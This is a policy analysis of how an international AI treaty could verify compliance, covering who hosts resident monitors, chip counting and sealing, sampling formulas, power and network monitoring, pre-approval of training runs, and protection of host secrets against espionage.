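Drafters might therefore try to combine the two tests. Suppose a party must host if it has 10 percent of the world total or 100,000 H100-equivalents. In a world of 20 million, 10 percent is 2 million, so any country that meets the share test also meets the absolute test. The rule binds all five countries and requires twenty missions, and the share test makes no difference unless the world total drops below 1 million. If the drafters write "and" instead of "or", the absolute test makes no difference and E does not have to host.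 For a share threshold s, an absolute threshold a and a world total T, the threshold under the "or" rule is the smaller of sT and a, and under the "and" rule it is the larger.

The combination is more useful if an absolute threshold for each site determines whether it needs residents, and a share threshold for each country determines who sends them. A and B would then host each other's monitors at their big sites. C, D and E would host monitors from an international agency, and only at sites above the absolute threshold. E's 200,000 chips would no longer escape resident monitoring, and the treaty wouldn't need twenty national missions.

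Drafters can calculate the absolute threshold from the rule that the monitors are there to verify. If F is the forbidden amount of computing, r is the effective speed of one H100-equivalent and t is the time between visits, the largest site that can safely do without residents has

N = F ÷ (r × t)

N is the number of H100-equivalents that could reach the ban threshold between visits. If visits are 90 days apart and each chip runs at an effective 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, N is about 26,000 for a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP and about 260 for MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The earlier figure of about 500 chips assumed that the illegal run started at a random time. Low-precision arithmetic would halve both values of N.

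E could evade this rule by dividing its 200,000 chips among eight sites of 25,000 each, all just below the threshold. If fast links joined the sites, E could still train its model in about 12 days. The rule should therefore count linked sites as one, much as MIRI's draft counts linked machines as one cluster. It should also limit the total number of chips at a country's smaller sites.

The absolute threshold would also need regular cuts. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the safe size falls from 26,000 to about 8,600 after one year and 2,900 after two. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff can lower the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could block an extension, and each would have an interest in doing so if the lower limit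 brought more of its own sites under monitoring.

The parties could find the sites in stages. Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters would take up to two years, although the treaty text allows only 120 days for all clusters. Resident monitors could start at the sites registered on the first day, which hold most of the chips.

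### Adjusting the amount of monitoring

If the hosting threshold is 10 percent of the world's chips, a country with 10.1 percent has far heavier obligations than one with 9.9 percent. Some older treaties instead required more inspection of countries with larger holdings.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of inspections, which after the main reductions was 15 percent of the number of military units and other sites with such weapons it had declared. A country that had declared 40 had to accept six inspections a year, and no single country could claim more than half of them. A similar quota could cover data centres that are too small for resident monitors, and limiting each inspecting country's share would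 reassure small parties that a rival couldn't use up the whole quota.

Negotiators of the same treaty wanted to prevent any country from having more than about a third of the weapons in Europe. They wrote this limit as fixed numbers, such as 13,300 tanks out of 40,000, so that nobody had to recalculate a percentage. An AI treaty could likewise write a 10 percent threshold as 2 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million and revise the number every year. Between revisions, a party would know whether it was over the threshold and could not change its status by disputing another country's total.

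Nuclear safeguards offer a more refined formula. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, sets a maximum for routine inspections at different kinds of facility. At plants other than reactors and sealed stores that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, the maximum is

30 × √E inspector-days a year,

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". This unit counts plutonium at its full weight and enriched uranium at a lower one that depends on the enrichment, much as H100-equivalents put different chips on one scale. A plant with 400 effective kilograms can have up to 600 inspector-days a year. A plant with 1,600 can have 1,200, so four times as much material brings only twice as much inspection. The maximum for such a plant is never lower than one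 and a half inspector-years, which the document counts as 450 days.

The square root makes sense for data centres. A team that watches 400,000 chips doesn't need four times as many people as one that watches 100,000, since both have gates, cables and records to check. The minimum also suits resident monitors, because somebody has to be on duty at night even at a fairly small site. But paragraph 80 sets a ceiling to protect the host from too much inspection, and an AI treaty would also need a floor below which the host could not reduce monitoring. Negotiators shouldn't count on having such a formula at the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA's model agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding.

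### What a small party gets for hosting

E gives up some privacy and can demand little in return. If it hosts an agency's monitors but sends none of its own to A or B, the arrangement isn't reciprocal from E's point of view. Scher and colleagues warn of a related danger in their own lighter rules for national-security sites, since such differences could hurt the agreement if parties see them as unfair.

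The draft treaty offers access to AI chips as compensation. Parties can normally buy chips from one another, while sales to countries outside the treaty are refused by default. For a country without its own chip industry, this access may be worth more than a team of monitors in another country's data centre. The offer doesn't cover chipmaking machines, which even a party can buy only with the Executive Council's unanimous consent, because it could build factories and then leave the treaty.

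MIRI adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and that wealthier parties should give lower-income ones technical support and help cover their costs. It expects monitoring to be expensive for a small economy. The founding parties would therefore pay for much of the early work, when fewer members would have more outsiders to monitor. Countries that stay out could face import bans on their AI services as well as the loss of chips.

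These benefits would probably persuade many countries to join, but they don't help E find out whether A and B are keeping the rules. If a failure in A could harm the whole world, E has as much reason as any country to care. The treaty could give every host the right to read the reports that A's and B's monitors file, with trade secrets removed, and to place a few of its own citizens in the agency's teams. If C, D and E could also send a joint team to A's largest sites, they would get some of the reassurance of the "either" rule with one extra mission instead of three.

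## Choosing the facilities and defining the monitors' daily checks

Treaty parties can't station resident monitors at every large data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. That estimate was probably too low even then. If each data centre had 30 residents, as Votkinsk did, the parties would need between 10,000 and 40,000 people. Many of these data centres hold no AI chips, but the parties would still have to choose which AI sites justify a permanent team and decide what the team should do each day.

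### Which sites should have residents

The largest data centres should get resident monitors first, especially those that previously trained frontier models. Scher and colleagues think these sites could contribute most to forbidden training and so might need the most monitoring. The sites already have fast cables between their chips and staff who know how to manage a big training run. Under the draft treaty, a party may not spread its chips over so many locations that monitoring them all becomes infeasible. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Residents could then live at the few sites with most of the chips, while visiting monitors covered the rest.

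Chip plants are good candidates because there are so few of them. The draft would track AI chips through memory and processor production, packaging, testing and server assembly, and would halt production wherever tracking wasn't feasible. Packaging, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, is probably the best step for a resident monitor. By then the product is recognisably an AI chip, and no other company does advanced packaging on a scale comparable to TSMC's. A resident there could record each chip's serial number before it goes to warehouses and resellers. Visiting monitors would be a poor substitute, because production never stops and an uncounted chip is hard to find later.

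Laboratories need resident monitors only if the treaty restricts research. If it only caps the size of training runs, a foreign government has no reason to read a company's messages, and asking for that access will make governments much less willing to sign.

Visits and instruments are enough for most other places. If a party has switched off its surplus chips and locked them in a storeroom, seals and cameras can show that they are still there. Clusters too small to reach the limit between visits also don't need resident monitors.

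### The methods in the MIRI draft

To check how declared data centres use their chips, Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lists six methods, and the coalition's technical staff can add others:

- inspectors on site;
- tamper-proof cameras;
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic, taken outside the chips;
- mechanisms on the chips themselves, possibly including a way to disable them remotely;
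- the operator's declarations of what the chips are doing;
- reruns of declared work, to check those declarations.

The technical staff may also limit the speed of the links between chips, the chips' rate of operations or their numerical precision, to make permitted work easier to distinguish from forbidden work.

If the staff judge that these methods can't provide enough assurance about some hardware, its owner must power it off, and inspectors or another approved method must continually verify that it stays off. This rule gives the host a strong reason to help, because an unverifiable chip earns no money, and it gives the monitors a simple fallback. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the one measure that stays reliable when all others leave doubt, partly because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point.

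Scher and colleagues leave the details to unwritten annexes. To see what a daily routine might involve, suppose that the six Chinese engineers in Texas monitor 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site once trained frontier models but is now allowed only to run finished ones.

### Checking the building

Before the engineers count anything, they must make sure they have seen the whole building. The host gives them floor plans and drawings of the electrical and cooling systems. The engineers then walk through every room, measure it, and trace the power lines and pipes. If a wall is two metres from where the plan shows it, or a cable leads somewhere unexpected, the host has to explain why. The IAEA's inspectors check nuclear plants against their designs in much the same way.

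The engineers can use the electrical drawings as a cross-check. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, or perhaps 100 megawatts with cooling and other equipment. If the site has transformers for 200 megawatts, the engineers should ask what the rest is for. The explanation may be innocent, such as a planned extension.

After the first survey, the team can recheck a few rooms at random each week and return after any building work. None of this needs new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which grades 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative", rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". The survey shows where chips could be, but not what they compute or what a fibre-optic cable leaving the site connects to.

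### Counting and sealing the chips

Next, the engineers compare the host's register of chips with what is in the racks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a procedure for this kind of check, for American officials who want to know whether exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. The company uploads its documents before the inspection. Inspectors compare the number of chips and their serial numbers with the company's records, and write a report that lists any discrepancies, the explanations offered and what should happen next.

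The same guidance tells inspectors to check who is showing them around. It cites the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Resident monitors can check identities more easily than visiting inspectors because they know the regular staff by sight after a few weeks.

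A serial number on a label doesn't prove which chips are inside a server. Engineers can open a sample of servers and look at the chips, and in principle a chip could also prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's reported location, and that chips probably need better security before governments can rely on such keys.

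Once the engineers have counted a rack, they can put a numbered seal on it that shows whether anyone has opened it. After that, they mostly check seals, which is much quicker than recounting. The IAEA works this way at nuclear sites, with more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that AI verification should also aim to make tampering detectable, rather than wait for tamper-proof equipment.

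Unlike a drum of uranium, a rack of servers needs frequent repair. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, technicians in Texas would replace about 14 a day. A resident monitor can stand beside the technician, record the old and new serial numbers and apply a fresh seal. Inspectors returning after three months would find more than a thousand replacements, with only the host's records to explain them.

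### How many chips to check

The engineers can't open 100,000 chips' worth of servers every week, so they check a random sample. If a fraction f of the items is wrong, a single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent checks all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one wrong item is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the items are wrong and the engineers check 299, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 299 are correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent. At two minutes each, the checks would take about ten hours of work, which two people could finish in a shift. The number of checks needed rises quickly as errors get rarer.

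| Share of items that are wrong | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the site, so a sample of 299 works about as well for a million chips as for 10,000.

The formula assumes that the engineers choose at random, and that the host can't predict their choice or correct a problem after hearing it. Each check also has to be independent, so examining 72 chips in each of four racks doesn't count as 288 checks if the problems are likely to be in the same few racks. The engineers have to recognise a wrong item when they see one. If they notice only half of the wrong items they examine, f is effectively halved, and they need 598 checks instead of 299. They can sample only from the items they know about, so the formula doesn't cover a room missing from the plans.

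Suppose the engineers check 299 chips and find nothing wrong. If 1 percent or more of all the chips had been wrong, a sample of that size would have included at least one of them at least 95 percent of the time. People can easily misread this result as a 95 percent chance that every chip is in order.

Sampling is much better at finding a widespread problem than a small one. MIRI's draft allows a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents to go unmonitored, so a negotiator might want to know at once if more than 16 chips had gone missing. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 16 missing chips among 100,000, the engineers would have to check about 17,000 different chips. At 300 a day, that would take about two months, so the team also needs to watch the exits.

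### Watching the doors

Monitors at a data centre could use the basic procedure from Votkinsk, with smaller scales and no railcars. They would check whether each departing lorry or pallet could hold AI hardware, and look inside if it could. They would also check what comes in. Because an AI processor is far smaller than a missile stage, the team would have to agree with the host on rules for bags and service vehicles, similar to those at a diamond mine.

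The draft by Scher and colleagues makes this easier by requiring the coalition's technical staff to approve every transfer of AI chips and let inspectors observe it. If the monitors see a chip leave without an approval, they know that something is wrong, even if they don't know where the chip is going. The draft's timetable also puts monitors at the major data centres on the first day, to keep owners from removing chips before anyone has counted them.

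The equipment for this work exists. Door checks can show that the declared chips stayed on the site and that no others were brought in. They can't stop someone from taking a trained model out, since it's only a file. To prevent that, the team has to look at what the chips are doing.

### Comparing power use with declared work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did and for how long. The verifier confirms as much of the register as possible, and the operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours would not be enough for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

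The Texas site has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours, assuming each H100-equivalent performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the engineers can explain 99 percent of the site's computing, the remaining 24,000 chip-hours a day would add up to an illegal training run in 23 days. A 1 percent error in the power meter would leave the same amount of computing unexplained. Measuring total power is therefore a good way to catch a site that is running when its operator says it is idle, but it can't enforce a limit this low by itself.

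Monitors can learn more from the pattern of power use than from the total, because training and inference load a chip differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative conditions. The paper, published in April 2026, adds that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against an operator trying to fool them.

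Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that two other teams' classifiers reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy in 2026 but did much worse against some kinds of disguised training that were missing from their training data. Kimpson instead recorded the electric current of a single NVIDIA H200 chip while it did permitted work (idling or running a finished model), then trained a program to recognize those recordings and flag anything else. The program needed no examples of cheating, so the verifier didn't have to guess how the operator might cheat.

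The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had mixed into permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Kimpson also found that the method depends on the quality of the original recording. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the alarm goes off almost constantly, but the problem is at least obvious. A contaminated recording is more dangerous, because the program can then miss hidden training. His remedies require someone on site. The verifier should witness the recording and spread it over several days, since with a short recording from one day, the program wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier should also run some known training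 from time to time to check that the alarm still works. Resident monitors could do all of this, and it might be their most useful work.

Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model, a far smaller setup than a frontier data centre. At a large site, false alarms could overwhelm a resident team. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the six engineers would get about 270,000 alarms a day. That is a crude extrapolation from a single alarm, and engineers could combine signals from many chips or put sensors on a changing sample to reduce the number. But until someone solves this problem, a method that works on one chip could be unusable at a large site. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, the program reacted to non-AI work, such as plain matrix multiplication, much as it did to training.

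Counters inside the chips might eventually give better information. H100s already count their operations and the traffic on their links, but NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and they wouldn't withstand tampering by a hostile owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years before enough chips have them.

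### Watching the network

Network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, could provide a much more detailed record than a power meter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture an AI cluster's traffic for later checking, in a way that both sides could trust. The design is schematic and deliberately does not address whether the recorded work is allowed. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers also have yet to work out how to show from the traffic that a cluster did only what its operator claimed.

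Limiting the traffic is simpler than interpreting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of putting chips in groups of 128, with fast links within each group but links to everything else too slow for training across groups. According to the report, this is probably feasible with minor changes to existing technology. The monitors wouldn't need to see any code.

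At the Texas site, all 100,000 chips together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 5.6 hours, whereas a group of 128 would need about six months. The engineers would check each day that the slow links were still slow and that nobody had added a cable, though missing one day would hardly matter.

The protection is incomplete. MIRI's draft has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, and one group could reach that in 18 days. Researchers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections, so the safe speed would have to come down over time. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research into such methods for this reason. Still, slow links are the best near-term option for a site that is only allowed to run finished models, and drafters should ask for them before sensors on every chip.

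### Rerunning a sample of the work

The operator in Texas declares each job, including the model, code and data it used. A verifier can test a declaration by repeating a small part of the job and comparing the results. If the operator described the job honestly, the results should match, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

It is hard to find a place to do this, because the operator won't send its model to a Chinese computer and the Chinese engineers won't believe a result from an American one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore calls for a data centre that both sides trust to keep the material secret, but says this would be hard to achieve. One of the schemes that Harack and colleagues consider workable within a few years also needs such a centre, along with special verification hardware at the monitored sites.

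Engineers have started to build parts of a verification system. The hardware company Amodo is making a pilot system for rerunning work, with network taps on a rack of H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. IFP recommends that the US government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. This is encouraging, but a pilot on one rack is much smaller than a system that would have to cover 100,000 chips.

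Once rerunning becomes practical, the team won't have to rerun much, because the sampling formula also works here if the engineers sample chip-hours instead of jobs. Suppose one job in 1,000 is an illegal training run. If the engineers picked jobs at random, they would have to rerun 950 to have a 95 percent chance of including it. But if the run used 1 percent of the site's chip-hours, they would need only 299 random chip-hours for the same chance. A run using that share of the site would take 23 days to reach MIRI's limit, so the engineers could rerun 13 chip-hours a day and probably find it in time. The same daily sample would have about a 97 percent chance of including part of a run that took over the whole site for 5.6 hours, but that run would already be finished.

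This calculation assumes that the engineers have a trustworthy record of each chip-hour, and that a rerun always exposes a false declaration. It also doesn't help with harmful work that the operator describes truthfully. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to verify whether someone is making a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous, such as research that would lead to superintelligence. In August 2025, they thought this mattered less because AI systems didn't yet seem capable enough to help much with such research. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so a data centre that only runs finished models is no longer as safe as they assumed.

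### Approving a training run before it starts

Some sites would still train models legally. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have approved it in writing. The closest everyday parallel is the American slaughterhouse, which may not operate without federal inspectors on site.

The developer first reports the run to the coalition's technical staff, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the computing it will use. The staff examine this material under supervision, and a log records what they looked at. If the developer doesn't give them enough access, they can refuse the run for that reason alone. The inspectors then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The developer may make small changes during training if the staff agreed to them in advance,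 and it must hand over intermediate versions of the model on request. The staff can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

This is the strongest check in the draft because it comes before the computing starts. It is also feasible today, since the inspectors mainly have to read code. But they would be approving a plan, so they would need the power and network measurements to know that the chips carried it out.

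The rule would create a lot of paperwork at large sites. With low-precision arithmetic, the whole Texas site could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 100 seconds, so almost any serious training there would need two signatures. Because the draft sets no deadline for signing, either government could delay the other's work indefinitely without claiming a violation. The technical staff may exempt certain work, such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A negotiator should ask for a deadline, and for written reasons when an inspector refuses.

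### Reporting home

The American monitors at Votkinsk wrote a joint report every month. The Texas team would need to report every day, because a violation could be over before a monthly report was due. A short standard form would be enough on most days. It would record the seals checked, the chips replaced, the lorries opened, the share of chip-hours that the team could explain, and the results of any reruns. The host would countersign it and could add comments.

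The form should also record what the team could not do. If the host closed a hall for four hours because of a water leak, that may be reasonable, but someone in Beijing should be able to see that it was the third leak in a month. For urgent matters, the engineers need a secure telephone line and the right to use it without first agreeing on the wording with the host. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which is a reason to investigate but not yet an accusation. The daily report should treat alarms the same way.

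### Monitors in a laboratory

Under the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposes, monitors would read messages, work logs and code instead of checking seals. Honest monitors will agree on how many items are in a rack, but they may disagree about whether the work described in research notes is allowed.

The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, restricts improvements in training methods that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI, but it encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery. A researcher might find a way to train a chemistry model with a tenth less computing. If the same method worked on a general-purpose model, it would be unclear whether the research still counted as chemistry. The draft gives such questions to a special division of the technical staff, which can also move the boundary as the field changes. A monitor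 would need to be nearly as good a researcher as the people she was watching to recognize when to refer a question to that division.

Research is also easier to move than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Determined intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but they might miss a handful of people with a new idea and ordinary computers. A monitor at their former employer would see only that they had left.

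Training runs can give monitors some indirect evidence of forbidden research. If inspectors find an unfamiliar technique in the code of a run they have to approve, it may have come from such research. Some restrictions on research can also be written as limits on quantities. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors monitor how much computing a company uses to run its own models internally, which would give a rough idea of how much research it has handed over to AI. A ceiling on that amount would be easier to check than a ban on "autonomous research", and drafters who want to restrict research should start with limits of this kind.

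### Undeclared sites

Even a perfect resident team can verify only its own site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as violations require less of that capacity.

The paper starts with a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Some of the other 4.5 million probably belong to smaller companies that investigators could identify with more work. The paper guesses that identifying them would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

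Satellites can find the bigger sites. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore estimates that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. It can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it suggests that those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. These figures rest on one public study, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

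A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach MIRI's limit in a little over two days. Residents at declared sites can't prevent that, however many there are, but a trustworthy count at every declared site would tell investigators how many chips are missing from the total. Residents at chip plants can help more. If they record every new chip and follow it to a declared site, a hidden site can't grow or replace its failed hardware, and investigators only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement.

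Those chips would wear out, but perhaps not fast enough to offset improvements in algorithms. If half of the chips at a hidden site failed within three years while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, each remaining chip would become 27 times as useful, and the site would end up more than 13 times as dangerous as it was at the start.

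## Staffing the posts and protecting the host's secrets

Daily checks of this sort would put employees of a rival government inside a valuable facility for months, with floor plans, a badge and a good reason to ask questions, which would give them excellent opportunities to spy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists fear of Chinese espionage among the obstacles to bringing China and the United States into the same international body, and American AI companies would probably make it their first objection.

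Harack and colleagues describe the problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security. This tradeoff has hindered or prevented inspections before. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he worried they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have needed to see the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

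### What a monitor could steal

A monitor who walks through a data centre sees the racks, cables and cooling pipes she came to check. Harack and colleagues think she is exceedingly unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive with her eyes and ears alone. The risk is higher if she is given a computer terminal, and higher still if she works in a laboratory. The protection needed also depends on the kind of secret.

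| Secret | What the monitors need to establish | Main protection | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Which model is running | No storage devices leave the site, and the line home is slow | Little, unless an insider helps |
| Training methods | Whether a run uses only permitted techniques | Read-only terminals in a closed room | Anything a monitor can remember |
| Customer data | Whether a job was what the operator declared | Most records stay sealed, and monitors open a small sample | The contents of the sample |
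| Military work | That the chips are not training a banned model | Separate buildings, with more instruments and fewer people | The site's size and location |
| Site security | Where the chips and cables are | Escorts, and no access to guard rotas or alarm systems | The floor plan and its weak points |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which makes a one-terabyte file. The monitors need a secure line to their capital, but the host could insist on one that carries only 10 kilobits per second, which is enough for speech. Sending the model over that line would take about 25 years, although a page of notes about a new training method would still go through in less than three seconds.

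The ban on removing storage devices in MIRI's draft treaty therefore protects weights much better than ideas. To enforce it, the host would need the right to search monitors for devices at the door of the server hall, even if the monitors otherwise have diplomatic privileges.

The host has to protect ideas through managed access, which limits what the monitors see. Escorts can keep monitors to an agreed route, and staff can cover a whiteboard or switch off a screen before the monitors arrive. Nuclear inspectors have long worked with covers over equipment and with measurements taken from the outside. If the monitors suspect that a cover hides AI chips, the host should have to show them that it doesn't, as at the gate in Votkinsk.

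When monitors have to read code, they can use a terminal that lets them search and read but not copy or change anything. A log of what they read helps the host notice a monitor who keeps opening files that have nothing to do with the treaty. But the log also shows the host what the monitors suspect. If American intelligence had told monitors in China to look at one researcher's experiments, Chinese officials might identify the informant. The monitors could hide the search they care about among others chosen at random.

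Customer data is easier to protect, because the monitors rarely need it. Harack and colleagues describe a method called a cryptographic commitment. Every day, the operator runs each job record through a formula that produces a short string of characters, and gives the strings to the monitors. The strings don't reveal what the records contain. The monitors can later pick a few records to open and check against their strings, without seeing the other customers' conversations. If the operator has changed a record, it will no longer match its string.

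Details of site security are the hardest secret to keep, because the monitors must survey the building to be sure they have found all the chips. Monitors who learn where the power and cooling lines run also learn how to disable the site. Scher and colleagues partly welcome this vulnerability because chips gathered in known places are easier to disable if a party breaks the agreement, which they argue may deter a party from trying. This is unlikely to reassure a host, but it could at least keep the building's drawings in a locked room on site.

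### Instruments that answer only yes or no

An instrument can sometimes inspect something secret so that the monitor doesn't have to. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices to check whether a closed container held weapons plutonium. The measurements would have revealed something about warhead design, so the developers put a barrier in the electronics that let only a pass or fail signal through.

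Confidential computing, a feature of the newest AI chips, could do something similar for AI. In the version the United Nations brief describes, both sides first review the code for a test. One side then supplies a model and the other supplies the test questions, and both learn only the result. According to the brief, the secrecy probably wouldn't survive every attack a state could mount. Experts disagree about whether engineers can build hardware that rival states could both rely on. Optimists think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

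Tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors are a less ambitious option. They can measure how much energy a chip uses and how much data it communicates, but not what it computes. This limits verification, but it is also why a host might accept the devices.

Each side will distrust an instrument built by the other. The host will suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the monitors will suspect that it is rigged to always show a passing result. One remedy is for the two sides to build ten identical devices together. The monitors choose one at random to install and another to take apart at home. The host keeps the installed device after use, in case it has stored secrets.

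The treaty also has to fix the monitors' questions in advance, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Suppose the monitors can choose an amount of computing and ask whether a training run used more than that. By halving the remaining range each time, they can distinguish a million possible values with 20 questions. If the rule sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the instrument should compare the run only with that limit.

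### Lighter access at military sites

Some hosts will refuse to let foreign monitors into certain buildings on any terms. MIRI's draft allows for this with lighter rules for national-security sites, where instruments would replace some of the foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues give the example of an intelligence agency whose data centre exceeds the limit of 16 H100-equivalents but has nothing to do with AI. The agency might want no monitoring at all, but the other parties still need to know that it isn't training a forbidden model.

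The draft doesn't say who decides whether a site is sensitive. Suppose each country has 20 large data centres, and the United States calls five of its sites sensitive while China calls 12 of its sites sensitive. American monitors would then have full access to eight Chinese sites, and Chinese monitors would have full access to 15 American ones. China might have good reasons, but Washington would suspect that one of the 12 housed a secret project. Lighter rules for sensitive sites could then look unfair, as Scher and colleagues fear.

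Drafters could reduce the problem by setting the same limit for both countries on the share of their chips that may be in sensitive sites. They could also forbid a host to reclassify a site after declaring it civilian. In exchange for hosting fewer monitors, a sensitive site should accept tighter limits on its machines, such as the restrictions on chips' numerical precision that the draft already lets the technical staff impose. Many physics simulations need high-precision arithmetic, whereas AI mostly uses low precision, so a weapons laboratory might be able to do its usual work on chips that are poor at training models.

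The simplest protection is to keep military computers out of the monitored facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from both ordinary data centres and sensitive military installations. START I similarly barred intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Separation is harder in existing buildings, where AI chips often share the floor with other computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that it may not always be worth the inconvenience.

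Armed forces may also want to hide where their chips are. Harack and colleagues outline hardware that could let a rival monitor chips closely without being able to locate them. Keeping the location secret would rule out resident monitors, since they can't live at a site without knowing where it is.

### Are the secrets already lost?

The whole-lab inspectors AI Frontiers proposes would see far more than MIRI's. AI Frontiers answers the espionage objection by arguing that a determined state can already get most of this information. Researchers change employers, publish papers and describe their breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. A foreign government could bribe or coerce an employee, break into the network, or hide spyware in hardware before the company buys it. AI Frontiers also argues that if one country raced ahead, its secrets would soon leak and its rival would catch up.

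Harack and colleagues agree that if outside spying already revealed everything an inspector might see, an inspection would expose no more of the host's secrets. But then neither government would need inspectors, since both would already know whether the other was cheating. Harack and colleagues also doubt that spying is that good. Security practices change, and one side may see much more than the other. A government may also be unable to use what it learns without exposing its source.

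The two positions can be reconciled, because stealing an idea takes only one success, while verification requires a full picture all the time. A state could spy well enough to steal a rival's best idea and still not know what the rival's laboratories did last week. AI Frontiers may therefore be right about the most valuable ideas, but it is less convincing about everything else in the logs, such as failed experiments, unfinished plans and weak points in the company's security.

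The leading country would also lose more from inspection. If American laboratories were a year ahead, their records could save Chinese researchers a year of failed experiments, while American inspectors in China would mostly read about things their own companies had already tried. Even if the leader's secrets would leak anyway, as AI Frontiers would argue, it matters whether they last two months or two years.

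A better reply to the leader's complaint is that a stolen method is worth less while a treaty forbids its use. A Chinese company that learned how to train a much stronger model couldn't legally train one unless the agreement collapsed. A leading country that opens its laboratories is therefore betting that the agreement will last.

The AI Frontiers argument covers finished models as well as research, but whether it is correct matters less for finished models, because inspectors can check a company's experiments without holding a copy of the weights. A host can protect the weights with little effort, so the chance that a spy might get them some other way is no reason to give them up.

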